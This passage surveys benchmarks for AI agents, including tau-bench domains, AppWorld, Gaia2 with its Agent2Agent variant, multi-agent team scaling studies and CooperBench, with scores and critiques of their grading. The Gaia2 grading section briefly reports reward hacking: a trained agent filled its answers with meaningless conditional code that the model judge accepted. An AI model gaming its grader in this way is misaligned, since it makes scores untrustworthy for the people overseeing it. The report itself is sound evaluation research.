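Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in the older domains, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises Sierra's results. In banking, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% by May 2026, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. In early December 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a list of independent test results, were Qwen3.8 Max (51.3%), Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). With only 97 tasks, these differences are too small to show which model is best. At the March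 launch, voice agents passed 26% to 38% of tasks under realistic conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer.

In Sierra's later, harder benchmark, *Hyper-τ-bench*, an agent has to build a customer-service agent from a company's records and can question a simulated client. The best agent working alone, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the tests. On tasks where only the client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements, none of the agents doing the building asked more than four questions. On tasks that an engineer's agents nearly always passed, builds scored 5% when the agent asked no questions, 15% when it asked one and 25% when it asked two. This suggests that even strong models still do worse when they fail to ask for information, although better agents may simply ask more questions.

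### New tasks in the same domains

High scores in the older domains could mean that agents have mastered the work or only that they have mastered these particular tasks. Keren and colleagues tested this with TASTE, a method that generates new tasks for the same shop, airline and phone company. Most designers write a story first and then work out which tools it needs. TASTE starts with the tools:

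1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tool calls, choosing each call according to the two before it. A language model judges whether each sequence is plausible, and the statistical model learns from those verdicts.
2. A program groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and picks a typical one from each group, so that the tasks cover many different combinations of tools.
3. A language model writes a customer and database records to fit each sequence. Another agent then tries to solve the task with the help of partial hints, and the program discards tasks it can't solve.
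4. A language model makes the tasks harder. The customer becomes vaguer and less cooperative, and the database gains decoys, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

The table gives single-attempt scores on the corrected τ²-bench tasks and on the new ones, with GPT-5.2 as the user:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% → 56% | 87% → 55% | 94% → 61% |
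| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% → 36% | 60% → 50% | 46% → 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58% → 34% | 69% → 61% | 62% → 47% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 48% → 36% | 67% → 54% | 80% → 61% |
| Qwen-32B | 36% → 10% | 56% → 39% | 28% → 31% |

The fall to 28% reported for Gemini 3 Flash in the paper's abstract is in its pass^3 on the airline tasks. With Gemini 3 Flash as the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell less, from 72% to 64% on the airline tasks. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from a tie for first place to fourth of six on those tasks.

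Faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the drop, because Keren and colleagues checked the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found them all valid. The deliberate increase in difficulty is a more likely explanation. Success rates were 36% to 55% lower on the tasks after step 4 than before it, which is about as large as the whole drop from τ²-bench for Gemini 3 Flash. So the study shows that an agent can score above 80% with cooperative customers and tidy records and do far worse when both are harder to deal with, but not that models had memorised the old tasks or that they fail on unfamiliar combinations of tools.

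### Simulated colleagues

TheAgentCompany, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in December 2024, has the agent work with simulated colleagues instead of customers. The agent works at a simulated software company with its own chat system, and some of the 175 tasks require it to ask other employees for information. Language models play these employees, each with a role and some facts the agent may need. In one run, a colleague told the agent whom to introduce itself to next, but the agent treated the task as finished and never contacted that person. The agent therefore has to choose whom to ask and follow up on the answers, which it doesn't have to do with a single customer. But the colleagues are there to help with the agent's task, and the benchmark scores only the agent.

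## Simulated phone apps, and apps replaced by agents: AppWorld and Gaia2

A personal assistant has to work across many apps. Arranging a dinner, for instance, can involve a calendar, a contact list and messages from several people. AppWorld and Gaia2 test agents on simulated versions of such apps. Gaia2 also has a variant in which other agents run the apps, and the assistant has to message those agents instead of using the apps directly. The tasks and the grader stay the same, so comparing scores shows how having to delegate affects an agent's performance.

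### AppWorld

*AppWorld* (2024), by Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, simulates nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), the apps have 457 APIs and about 370,000 rows of data on the lives of around 100 invented people. The agent writes code that calls the APIs, reads the result and writes more code. The 750 tasks take about ten API calls and 50 lines of code on average.

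Suppose a user asks the agent to pay back two roommates for groceries. After the run, a state-based check looks for the two payments in the Venmo data. It also looks for changes the user didn't ask for, such as a third payment or a deleted email.

When AppWorld launched, Trivedi and colleagues reported that GPT-4o solved about 49% of the normal test tasks and 30% of the "challenge" tasks, which use apps that don't appear in the training tasks. The highest score in WorkDL's *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal (test)*, a list of published results, is 91.2%, from March 2026. Scores on the normal tasks therefore have little room left to show differences between strong agents.

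### A phone whose clock keeps running

Nothing happens in AppWorld unless the agent acts. Its 100 simulated people have histories, but they never send a new message while the agent works. In *GAIA2* (2026), Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta describe a simulated smartphone that can change during a run without the agent acting. It has 12 apps with 101 tools and comes in ten versions, each filled with the emails, chats, contacts and appointments of a different invented user.

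One scenario goes as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother. The agent sends her a chat message and reports back.
2. The user asks the agent to forward the password to the user's father as soon as it arrives.
3. The agent starts checking the chat app, where it asked the question.
4. The mother replies by email instead. A notification appears in the agent's next input.
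5. The agent opens the email, sends the password to the father and tells the user.

No model plays the mother. Her email is an event that the scenario's designer scheduled in advance.

The program also measures how long the model takes to write each response and moves the simulated clock forward by that amount, so a slow model can miss something that a fast one would catch. The clock stops between turns, while the agent waits for the user.

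The 800 main scenarios fall into five categories of 160:

- **Execution:** make many changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.
- **Search:** find an answer, such as the city where most of the user's friends live.
- **Ambiguity:** notice that a request is impossible or unclear, such as a daily yoga session that clashes with other appointments.
- **Adaptability:** change the plan when something happens, such as a friend suggesting another time.
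- **Time:** act at the right moment, such as ordering a cab if no colleague replies within three minutes.

Another 320 scenarios come from making two variants of each scenario in a subset of 160. The Noise variant adds random tool failures and irrelevant events, and the Agent2Agent variant replaces the apps with agents.

### Grading every change

Gaia2's grader, called the verifier, doesn't compare final states. For each scenario, human annotators wrote down the smallest set of state-changing actions that solves it and which of them depend on others. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the platform that runs Gaia2, describes how the verifier compares an agent's run with this reference:

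1. It counts the agent's state-changing calls. The agent must have used each tool exactly as often as the reference does.
2. It pairs each reference action with one of the agent's. Details such as the identifier of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text, such as the body of the email, means the same thing.
3. It checks the order. If the reference says that B depends on A, the agent must have done A first.
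4. Where timing matters, it checks the delay. If an action should come $\Delta$ seconds after an earlier one, the agent must do it between $\Delta - 5$ and $\Delta + 25$ seconds.

The agent can look things up any number of times, because reading doesn't change anything. In the cab example, it has to place the order between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after the messages are sent.

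In a 2026 conference talk, Froger and colleagues argued that checking only the end state would pass an agent that breaks something and then repairs it. The verifier fails that agent. It also fails one that puts an appointment on the wrong day, notices and moves it, although the user might not mind. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), a translation of the benchmark into ten languages, found that counting actions in this way penalises harmless corrections and inflates the failure rate.

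Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model that judged the whole run at once. The model judge erred mainly by passing failed runs. Only 53% of the runs it passed had really succeeded, compared with 99% for the verifier.

According to *ARE*, the labels recorded what the verifier should have decided, so they may reflect its rules as well as people's views of whether the agent did a good job. Caciolai and colleagues later compared several versions of the verifier with majority human verdicts on English runs, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 to 0.73 over all the runs, but at least 0.93 on the part the language model decides. This suggests people disagreed mostly with the fixed rules.

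The part of the grading done by a model has also had faults. When Meta's researchers trained an agent with the verifier as its reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless conditional code, which the model judge accepted. They stopped this by adding a check on the style of messages.

### Scores on Gaia2

These are single-attempt scores, in percent, for seven of the 14 configurations that Froger and colleagues tested. "High" and "low" refer to how much GPT-5 reasons before it acts.

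| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
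| Qwen3-235B | 22.7 | 22.3 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 9.2 |

GPT-5 (high) had the best overall score, 42.1%, the average of its seven scores, but it failed every Time scenario. When Froger and colleagues changed the clock so that every action took one simulated second, however long the model took, its Time score rose to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Much of the difficulty was therefore speed, but even then both models failed most of these scenarios.

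Newer models do much better on the other main categories. Caciolai and colleagues, who also work at Meta, ran the original English scenarios in August 2026 and counted one as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Average | Search | Execution | Ambiguity | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 95.6% | 88.1% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 41.4% | 58.8% |
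| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 94.3% | 73.8% | 42.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 86.9% | 66.2% | 44.4% | 51.2% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 42.1% because they come from tests that allowed three attempts, used other harnesses and left out the three columns where models had the most trouble. The reference solutions to the 800 scenarios are also public, as *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) notes, so later models may have trained on them.

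*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports newer Time scores from a smaller set with 32 scenarios per category. Working alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 28% of the Time scenarios and Gemini 3 Flash passed 25%.

### Replacing the apps with agents

In the Agent2Agent variant, apps get their own agents, which can use the apps' tools. The main agent can't use those tools or see what they return, so it has to send the app agent a message describing a subtask. The app agent does the work and sends back a report. In the standard setting, every app has its own agent, and the same model plays both roles.

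Take the Search task about the user's friends. The user counts a contact as a friend if the two have had at least one one-to-one chat. An agent with direct access can list the chats, ignore the group conversations, look up each person's city and count. In the variant, the main agent might instead proceed like this:

1. It asks the chat agent for everyone with whom the user has had a one-to-one chat.
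2. It passes the names to the contacts agent and asks for their cities.
3. It counts the cities and answers the user.

Suppose the first message asks only for "everyone the user chats with". The chat agent may include people from group conversations, and the main agent can't notice the mistake because it doesn't see the tool output. The answer will then be wrong even if the contacts agent does its part perfectly. The correct answer is the same as before, so the designers didn't need new annotations.

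### Which models gained and which lost

Froger and colleagues conclude that working through app agents helps weaker models more than strong ones. Checking this requires each model's score on the same 160 scenarios with direct access to the apps, which the paper's noise experiment provides for Claude 4 Sonnet. Sonnet passed 31.2% of the scenarios with direct access and 27.9% through app agents, a drop small enough to be chance. In the noise experiment, Sonnet scored 35.0% with a low level of noise, higher than its 31.2% with none.

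For the other models, the average of the five main categories is a rough substitute, because the 160 scenarios come from all five. It is probably too high, since for Sonnet it gives 37.6%, six points above the measured score.

| Model | Average of the five main categories | Agent2Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2 | 17.9 | −30.3 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 37.8 | 24.6 | −13.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6 | 27.9 | −9.7 |
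| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0 | 20.4 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.2 | 9.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 5.2 | −3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 | 9.2 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 | 4.6 | +0.1 |

Only the two Llama models scored as high through app agents as this average, and their gains were tiny. GPT-4o was about as weak as Llama 4 Maverick but showed no gain. Weak models also have fewer points to lose. So the evidence that delegation helps weak models comes mostly from one such model.

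The clearest result is the drop in GPT-5 (high)'s score on Agent2Agent. The model passed 35.4% of the same 160 scenarios with random tool failures added, twice its Agent2Agent score, so harder scenarios can't explain the drop. On Agent2Agent it also did worse than GPT-5 (low), which reasons less. It may have run out of time, because the main agent and the app agents all take time to reason, and a scenario fails if it runs too long. Nobody has tested this by running Agent2Agent with the clock changed, as Froger and colleagues did for the Time scenarios.

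### More app agents

Researchers can also replace only some of the apps with agents. Froger and colleagues varied the proportion replaced, $r$, for two models, where $r = 0$ is the ordinary benchmark and $r = 1$ is the standard Agent2Agent setting.

As $r$ rose, Llama 4 Maverick made fewer faulty tool calls and gained more from repeated attempts. For a given number of tokens, Claude 4 Sonnet performed no better with app agents than without them, and its error rate hardly changed.

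Froger and colleagues suggest that delegation helps only when the main agent sets well-chosen subtasks and both sides reliably report what they know. Otherwise mistakes pass from one agent to the next. Delegation may also help in a simpler way, because each app agent deals with only one app's tools instead of all 101 tools, and the main agent doesn't have to read all their output. Feng and colleagues give this as one reason their sub-agents saved money on Gaia2. A weak model that gets lost in long inputs could benefit from shorter ones even if it delegates badly.

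### Different models in the two roles

Froger and colleagues then tested different models in the two roles. The team passed 8.5% of the scenarios with Llama 4 Maverick in both roles and 29.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet in both. The two mixed teams passed 16.2% and 18.3%.

The paper's table lists a score of 18.3% for the team with Llama as the main agent and Claude running the apps, but its text attributes that score to the team with those roles reversed. Until someone corrects this, readers can't tell from the experiment whether a strong model is more useful as the main agent or running the apps. The results do show that a stronger model helps in either role.

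The four scores also allow a check for whether copies of a model work especially well together. Let $J(m, a)$ be the score with model $m$ as the main agent and model $a$ running the apps, and write $C$ for Claude and $L$ for Llama. If each role simply added a fixed number of points, the two matched teams would together score as much as the two mixed teams. The difference is

$$J(C,C) + J(L,L) - J(C,L) - J(L,C) = 29.3 + 8.5 - 16.2 - 18.3 = 3.3.$$

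The standard error of this figure is about 3.5 points, so the data give no clear sign that copies understand each other better, regardless of which mixed team was which. But with only two models and three runs per team, a moderate advantage for copies could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Delegation without a partner's plans

The variant isolates delegation better than most tests of several agents because it keeps the scenarios and the grader fixed. The main agent has to divide the work, give each app agent the information it needs, and judge reports that it can't check against the raw data. It never has to decide whether delegating is worthwhile, because the researcher chooses which apps are replaced by agents.

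The comparison still changes several things at once. The main agent has to write messages and has less information, the team has more separate memories to work with, and the extra exchanges take up simulated time. A drop in the score doesn't show which of these changes caused it. One way to separate them would be to let the main agent see the tool outputs while the app agents still make the calls.

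The app agents also act only when asked, like the simulated phone owner in τ²-bench. They do one subtask, report back and have no tasks of their own, so they never compete for the same calendar slot or change a file the main agent relies on. *ARE* describes them as part of the environment, not as equal partners.

Companies may eventually offer agents in place of their APIs, and Froger and colleagues designed the variant with that in mind. Gaia2's shopping agent has no sales incentive, unlike a real shop's agent, which would work for the shop and might recommend the product with the highest margin.

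It is unclear how well current models do at even this limited kind of delegation. The newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dates from 30 September 2025, and the best Agent2Agent score there is still 32.5%, by Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* makes it easier to run other agents on Gaia2, but only on the five main categories, which don't include Agent2Agent.

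## Teams of agents on benchmarks made for one

Developers often take a task that one agent could do and divide it among several, hoping the team will do better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim and colleagues, is a large controlled test of this idea. Its first version covered 180 configurations, each pairing one model and one team layout with one of four benchmarks. The figures here come from the 2026 version, which covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks.

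### Five layouts on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025, in five layouts:

- Single: one agent does the whole task in at most 10 iterations.
- Independent: three agents work without communicating, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents for up to five rounds and combines their results.
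- Decentralized: three agents discuss the task for three rounds and agree on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message one another.

Every layout had the same tools and task prompts. The tasks included 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The other three benchmarks were Finance-Agent, PlanCraft and Workbench. Finance-Agent had 50 questions that each take a financial expert 15 to 30 minutes. In PlanCraft, the agent crafts items in the game Minecraft, and Workbench covers office tasks such as managing calendars and customer records.

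The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much each team's rate differed from it, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | not given |
| Workbench | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
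| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

Relative changes can make differences in score look larger than they are. The 80.8% gain on Finance-Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 points, and the 9.2% gain on BrowseComp-Plus is only 3 points. Across all benchmarks and layouts, the average change was −0.3%.

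### When splitting a task helps

One PlanCraft task is to make a diorite wall. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the required six pieces of diorite to the crafting grid, and crafts the wall.

A centralized team divided this among three agents. The first researched the recipe, which takes one call to look up. The second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third crafted the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team used part of its budget on messages about the other two subtasks.

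The steps also have to happen in order, so three agents can't finish sooner than one. And each time one agent passes the work to another, it may leave out something the next one needs.

On Finance-Agent, by contrast, a question about a merger has independent parts. One agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in sequence and didn't search widely enough.

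The PlanCraft result is weaker evidence about teams that can choose when to delegate, because Kim and colleagues fixed the team's layout in advance. A sensible orchestrator could otherwise have given the entire wall to one agent.

### Measuring the cost of coordination

Kim and colleagues compare the number of turns, or reasoning steps with their responses, that teams and single agents take. If $T$ is the average number of turns and $S$ the success rate, then

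$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} \times 100\%, \qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{S_{\text{team}}}{T_{\text{team}} / T_{\text{single}}}.$$

A centralized team took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, an overhead of 285%. The team succeeded 46.3% of the time. Dividing that rate by the ratio of the team's turns to the single agent's gives an efficiency of $0.463 / 3.85 \approx 0.12$, compared with 0.466 for the single agent.

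They also measure error amplification in two ways. The task-level measure compares failure rates:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - S_{\text{team}}}{1 - S_{\text{single}}}.$$

The trace-level measure is defined in words as the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, and is estimated from the tokens in each run's record.

| Measure | Single | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
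|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.120 | 0.132 | 0.074 |
| Error amplification, trace level | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table give slightly lower figures, from 0.98 for decentralized teams to 1.18 for independent ones. (The table's averages seem to cover mainly the original four benchmarks, since the single agent's average over all six is 45.5%.)

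The two measures differ so much because a team can make many mistakes, spend many tokens repairing them and still give the right answer, which raises the trace-level figure but not the task-level one. The task-level figure also can't exceed about 1.9, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time and a team that failed every task would score $1/0.534 \approx 1.9$.

In a January 2026 blog post about the first version, Kim and colleagues described the trace-level measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. That description makes 17.2 easy to misread as a ratio of failure rates, but independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%. The figure is also odd because agents that never communicate can't have coordination failures, and the paper's error counts list none for them.

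### Were the budgets equal?

In a fair comparison, the team and the single agent get the same amount of computation. According to the paper, they had equal budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per run, but some of its other figures are inconsistent with this. A single agent had at most 10 iterations, while centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns. Single agents and centralized teams also had nearly the same success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

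If the teams did have more compute, some of their gain on Finance-Agent may come from doing extra work rather than from how they divided it. Their losses on PlanCraft would then be even more striking, because they did worse despite the extra compute.

### The 45% threshold

The paper's best-known conclusion is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The title of the 2026 journal version states this more generally: *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

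The number comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. Let $P$ be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $n$ the number of agents. Leaving out a small term for duplicated work, the fitted effect of adding agents is

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial \log(1+n)} \approx 0.040 - 0.236\,P.$$

This is zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The formula predicts that adding agents improves performance below that point and reduces it above.

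The exact threshold is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 estimate were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The 0.236 is also uncertain, because the 260 results come from only six kinds of task and configurations on the same benchmark tend to behave alike. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. They still call saturation their most robust result, because the coefficient on the single agent's score remained significant. But that coefficient shows only that teams do better on tasks that are easier for one agent, not that a team's advantage disappears.

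The SWE-bench Verified results are better evidence for the general idea. GPT-5 nano solved 1 of the 20 tasks alone and 7 in a centralized or decentralized team. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 alone and between 6 and 11 in teams. Kim and colleagues report that 94% of the model-benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench fit the threshold. But each score is based on only 20 tasks, so luck could explain many of the individual differences. GPT-5 scored 30% alone on Terminal-Bench and 50% in a hybrid team, but the intervals overlap (10% to 50% and 30% to 70%).

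A team doesn't always help when a single agent does poorly. Single agents scored about the same on Finance-Agent, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, all well below 45%, but teams made large gains only on Finance-Agent. Whether the work can be divided into separate parts seems to matter at least as much as how well a single agent scores.

### Predicting the best layout

The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting. The first version reported 0.513 on four benchmarks. A regression that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so Kim and colleagues' measures of coordination add little.

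They also report that the formula picks the best layout in 87% of held-out cases, but those cases come from the same benchmarks. When they tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula chose the hybrid layout for all three, which was not the best for any of them.

GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The Gemini results suggest that newer models could still benefit from teams on this benchmark, although choosing the best of four layouts after seeing the scores somewhat inflates the team results.

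### Paying for more search

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports a much larger gain. A team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among its sub-agents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

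The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic writes that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem. It considers most coding a poor fit for teams, because the parts of a coding task depend on one another more than those of a research task.

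The 90.2% gain is good evidence that a team can be a practical way to spend more on a broad search, since each sub-agent has its own context window and together they can read more than fits in one. But it doesn't show that a team beats a single agent with the same budget. It is also a relative gain on a private test, from a company that sells the product.

Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent should win when budgets are equal. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains that their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $X$ be everything a sub-agent has read, $M$ the summary it passes on and $Y$ the correct answer. Since the sub-agent writes $M$ from $X$ alone,

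$$I(Y; M) \le I(Y; X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A single agent that reads $X$ directly therefore has at least as much to work with.

The weak point of proofs of this kind is the assumption, noted in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, that a single agent's accuracy doesn't depend on how much text is in its context. If long inputs reduce its accuracy, a short summary may help more than the complete record. Meyerson and colleagues, for example, completed a task of a million steps without an error by giving each step to a separate agent.

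Tran and Kiela's experiments mostly agree with their theory. According to *PACE* (2026), teams led by 7.7 points when the budget was 100 reasoning tokens, which cut the single agent off before it finished reasoning. At 500 tokens or more, the single agent led by 1 to 3.5 points.

*PACE* also pools over 700 comparisons from many studies. Teams trailed a single attempt by one agent by 3.2 points on average and were ahead in 37% of comparisons. One study supplied half of these single-attempt comparisons, and weighting all studies equally shrinks the deficit to 1 point. Against single models that could sample several answers, teams trailed by 5.1 points and were ahead in 24%. This second result is a reason to compare a team that makes several attempts with a single agent that can do the same.

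### Teams of small models

A team might also let cheap models replace an expensive one. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, including GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that require tools such as web search. Their orchestrator delegates to three sub-agents, one each for searching the web, running Python code and reading files.

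| System, with reasoning before acting | GAIA | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 8B model with tools | 21.8% | 40.0% | 45.5% |
| Team of 8B models | 23.0% | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| Single 32B model with tools | 23.0% | 45.0% | 60.1% |

The team of 8B models matched a single model with four times as many parameters on GAIA and beat it on AIME. But a single 8B model came within 1.2 points of both the team and the larger model on GAIA, so using a team made little difference there. When no model reasoned before acting, the 8B team scored 12.7%, below the single 8B agent's 15.2%.

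This team saved tokens, unlike Kim and colleagues' teams. The single agent reread its full history at every turn, while the orchestrator read a short record of results and goals. With reasoning turned on, the 8B team used about 43% fewer tokens than the single 8B agent. The saving may come more from the short record than from the division of labour, so a single agent with the same kind of memory would be a fairer comparison.

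Żywot and colleagues also found that the orchestrator matters more than its helpers. When they replaced the 8B sub-agents with 1.7B ones, the GAIA score stayed at 23.0%. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on BrowseComp-Plus, where three pairings of models scored 2 to 5 points higher when the stronger model was used for the sub-agents instead of the orchestrator. Those differences are small for a test of 100 questions. The sub-agents' jobs also differ, since running a given piece of code is easier than searching thousands of documents for evidence.

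### Current models

In two studies from November 2026, teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents did about as well as a single agent. *RoboTeam* (2026) has agents control many robot arms in real time. A single agent and three kinds of team each completed 27 to 29 tasks, but the teams took less than half as long on the median task. Within six hours, the teams completed 22 or 23 tasks, compared with 14 for the single agent.

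One of the teams created helpers only when there was work to share. The two with a fixed structure used 1.7 and 1.9 times as many tokens but were only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. So even when a team is worth using, giving the agents some choice about delegation can save tokens.

*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compared one agent with a team of agents in planning eight regional power systems. The two plans cost the same for five of the systems, but the team's plan was slightly more expensive for New York, Mexico and South Africa.

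These results are consistent with strong agents gaining little accuracy from a team, but *RoboTeam* also shows that success rates can miss differences in speed. With no time limit, the team and the single agent would look equally good.

### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied the records of failed team runs. Six experts first read 150 records, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and wrote down what went wrong. Three annotators then refined the definitions until they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. The result was a list of 14 failure modes in three categories:

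- System design has five modes: ignoring the task's requirements, ignoring an assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history and not recognising when the task is done.
- Misalignment between agents has six: restarting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and acting against one's own reasoning.
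- Task verification has three, which involve stopping too early or checking the result badly.

OpenAI's o1 then labelled 1,642 runs from seven team frameworks. It agreed with human labels 94% of the time, though it missed about a quarter of the failures that people had marked. Repeating steps was the most common design failure, at 15.7%, followed by not recognising the end of the task, at 12.4%.

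In one run on AppWorld, the agent in charge of the phone app knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and repeatedly failed to log in because it used the wrong username.

Some failures are easy to fix. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the chief product officer could end a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Cemri and colleagues raised task success by 9.4% with a workflow change that included giving the chief executive the final say.

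The list doesn't show how much harm comes from using a team, because a single agent can also repeat steps, forget the request or fail to check its work. To find out whether the team caused a failure, a researcher would have to give the same task to one agent with the same tools and budget. The models are also old, mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so the proportions may have changed.

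### What a team's score measures

All these studies test teams that one designer built for one goal. If a team fails to make a diorite wall, the reason may be a poor division of labour that the agents could not change. The score therefore measures how well the designer's arrangement suits the task and the model more than how well each agent would cooperate with others.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, points out that a pass rate can't show how much work the agents duplicated, how much overhead their messages added or how the team recovered when one agent got stuck. Kim and colleagues' measures of overhead and duplicated work cover some of this, but they describe the layout as a whole.

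Agents that work for different people can fail in other ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues' teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its context private, there is no shared conversation history to lose, but an agent may never find out that another has the ability it needs. A designer who assigns all the roles can prevent that problem.

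## Two coding agents in one repository: CooperBench

CooperBench tests pairs of coding agents that add different features to the same project at the same time. The second agent has its own feature to finish, unlike the simulated user in *SWE-Touch*, who only interferes with one agent's task. No orchestrator assigns the work or combines the results.

### Two features and a merge

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust, avoiding projects that SWE-bench uses. They started from real changes to each library and wrote other features that its developers might want at the same time. The features are small, with reference solutions that change 52 lines on average, usually in a single file.

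Features for the same version of a library form a pool, and every pair of features in a pool is a task. A pool of six features therefore gives

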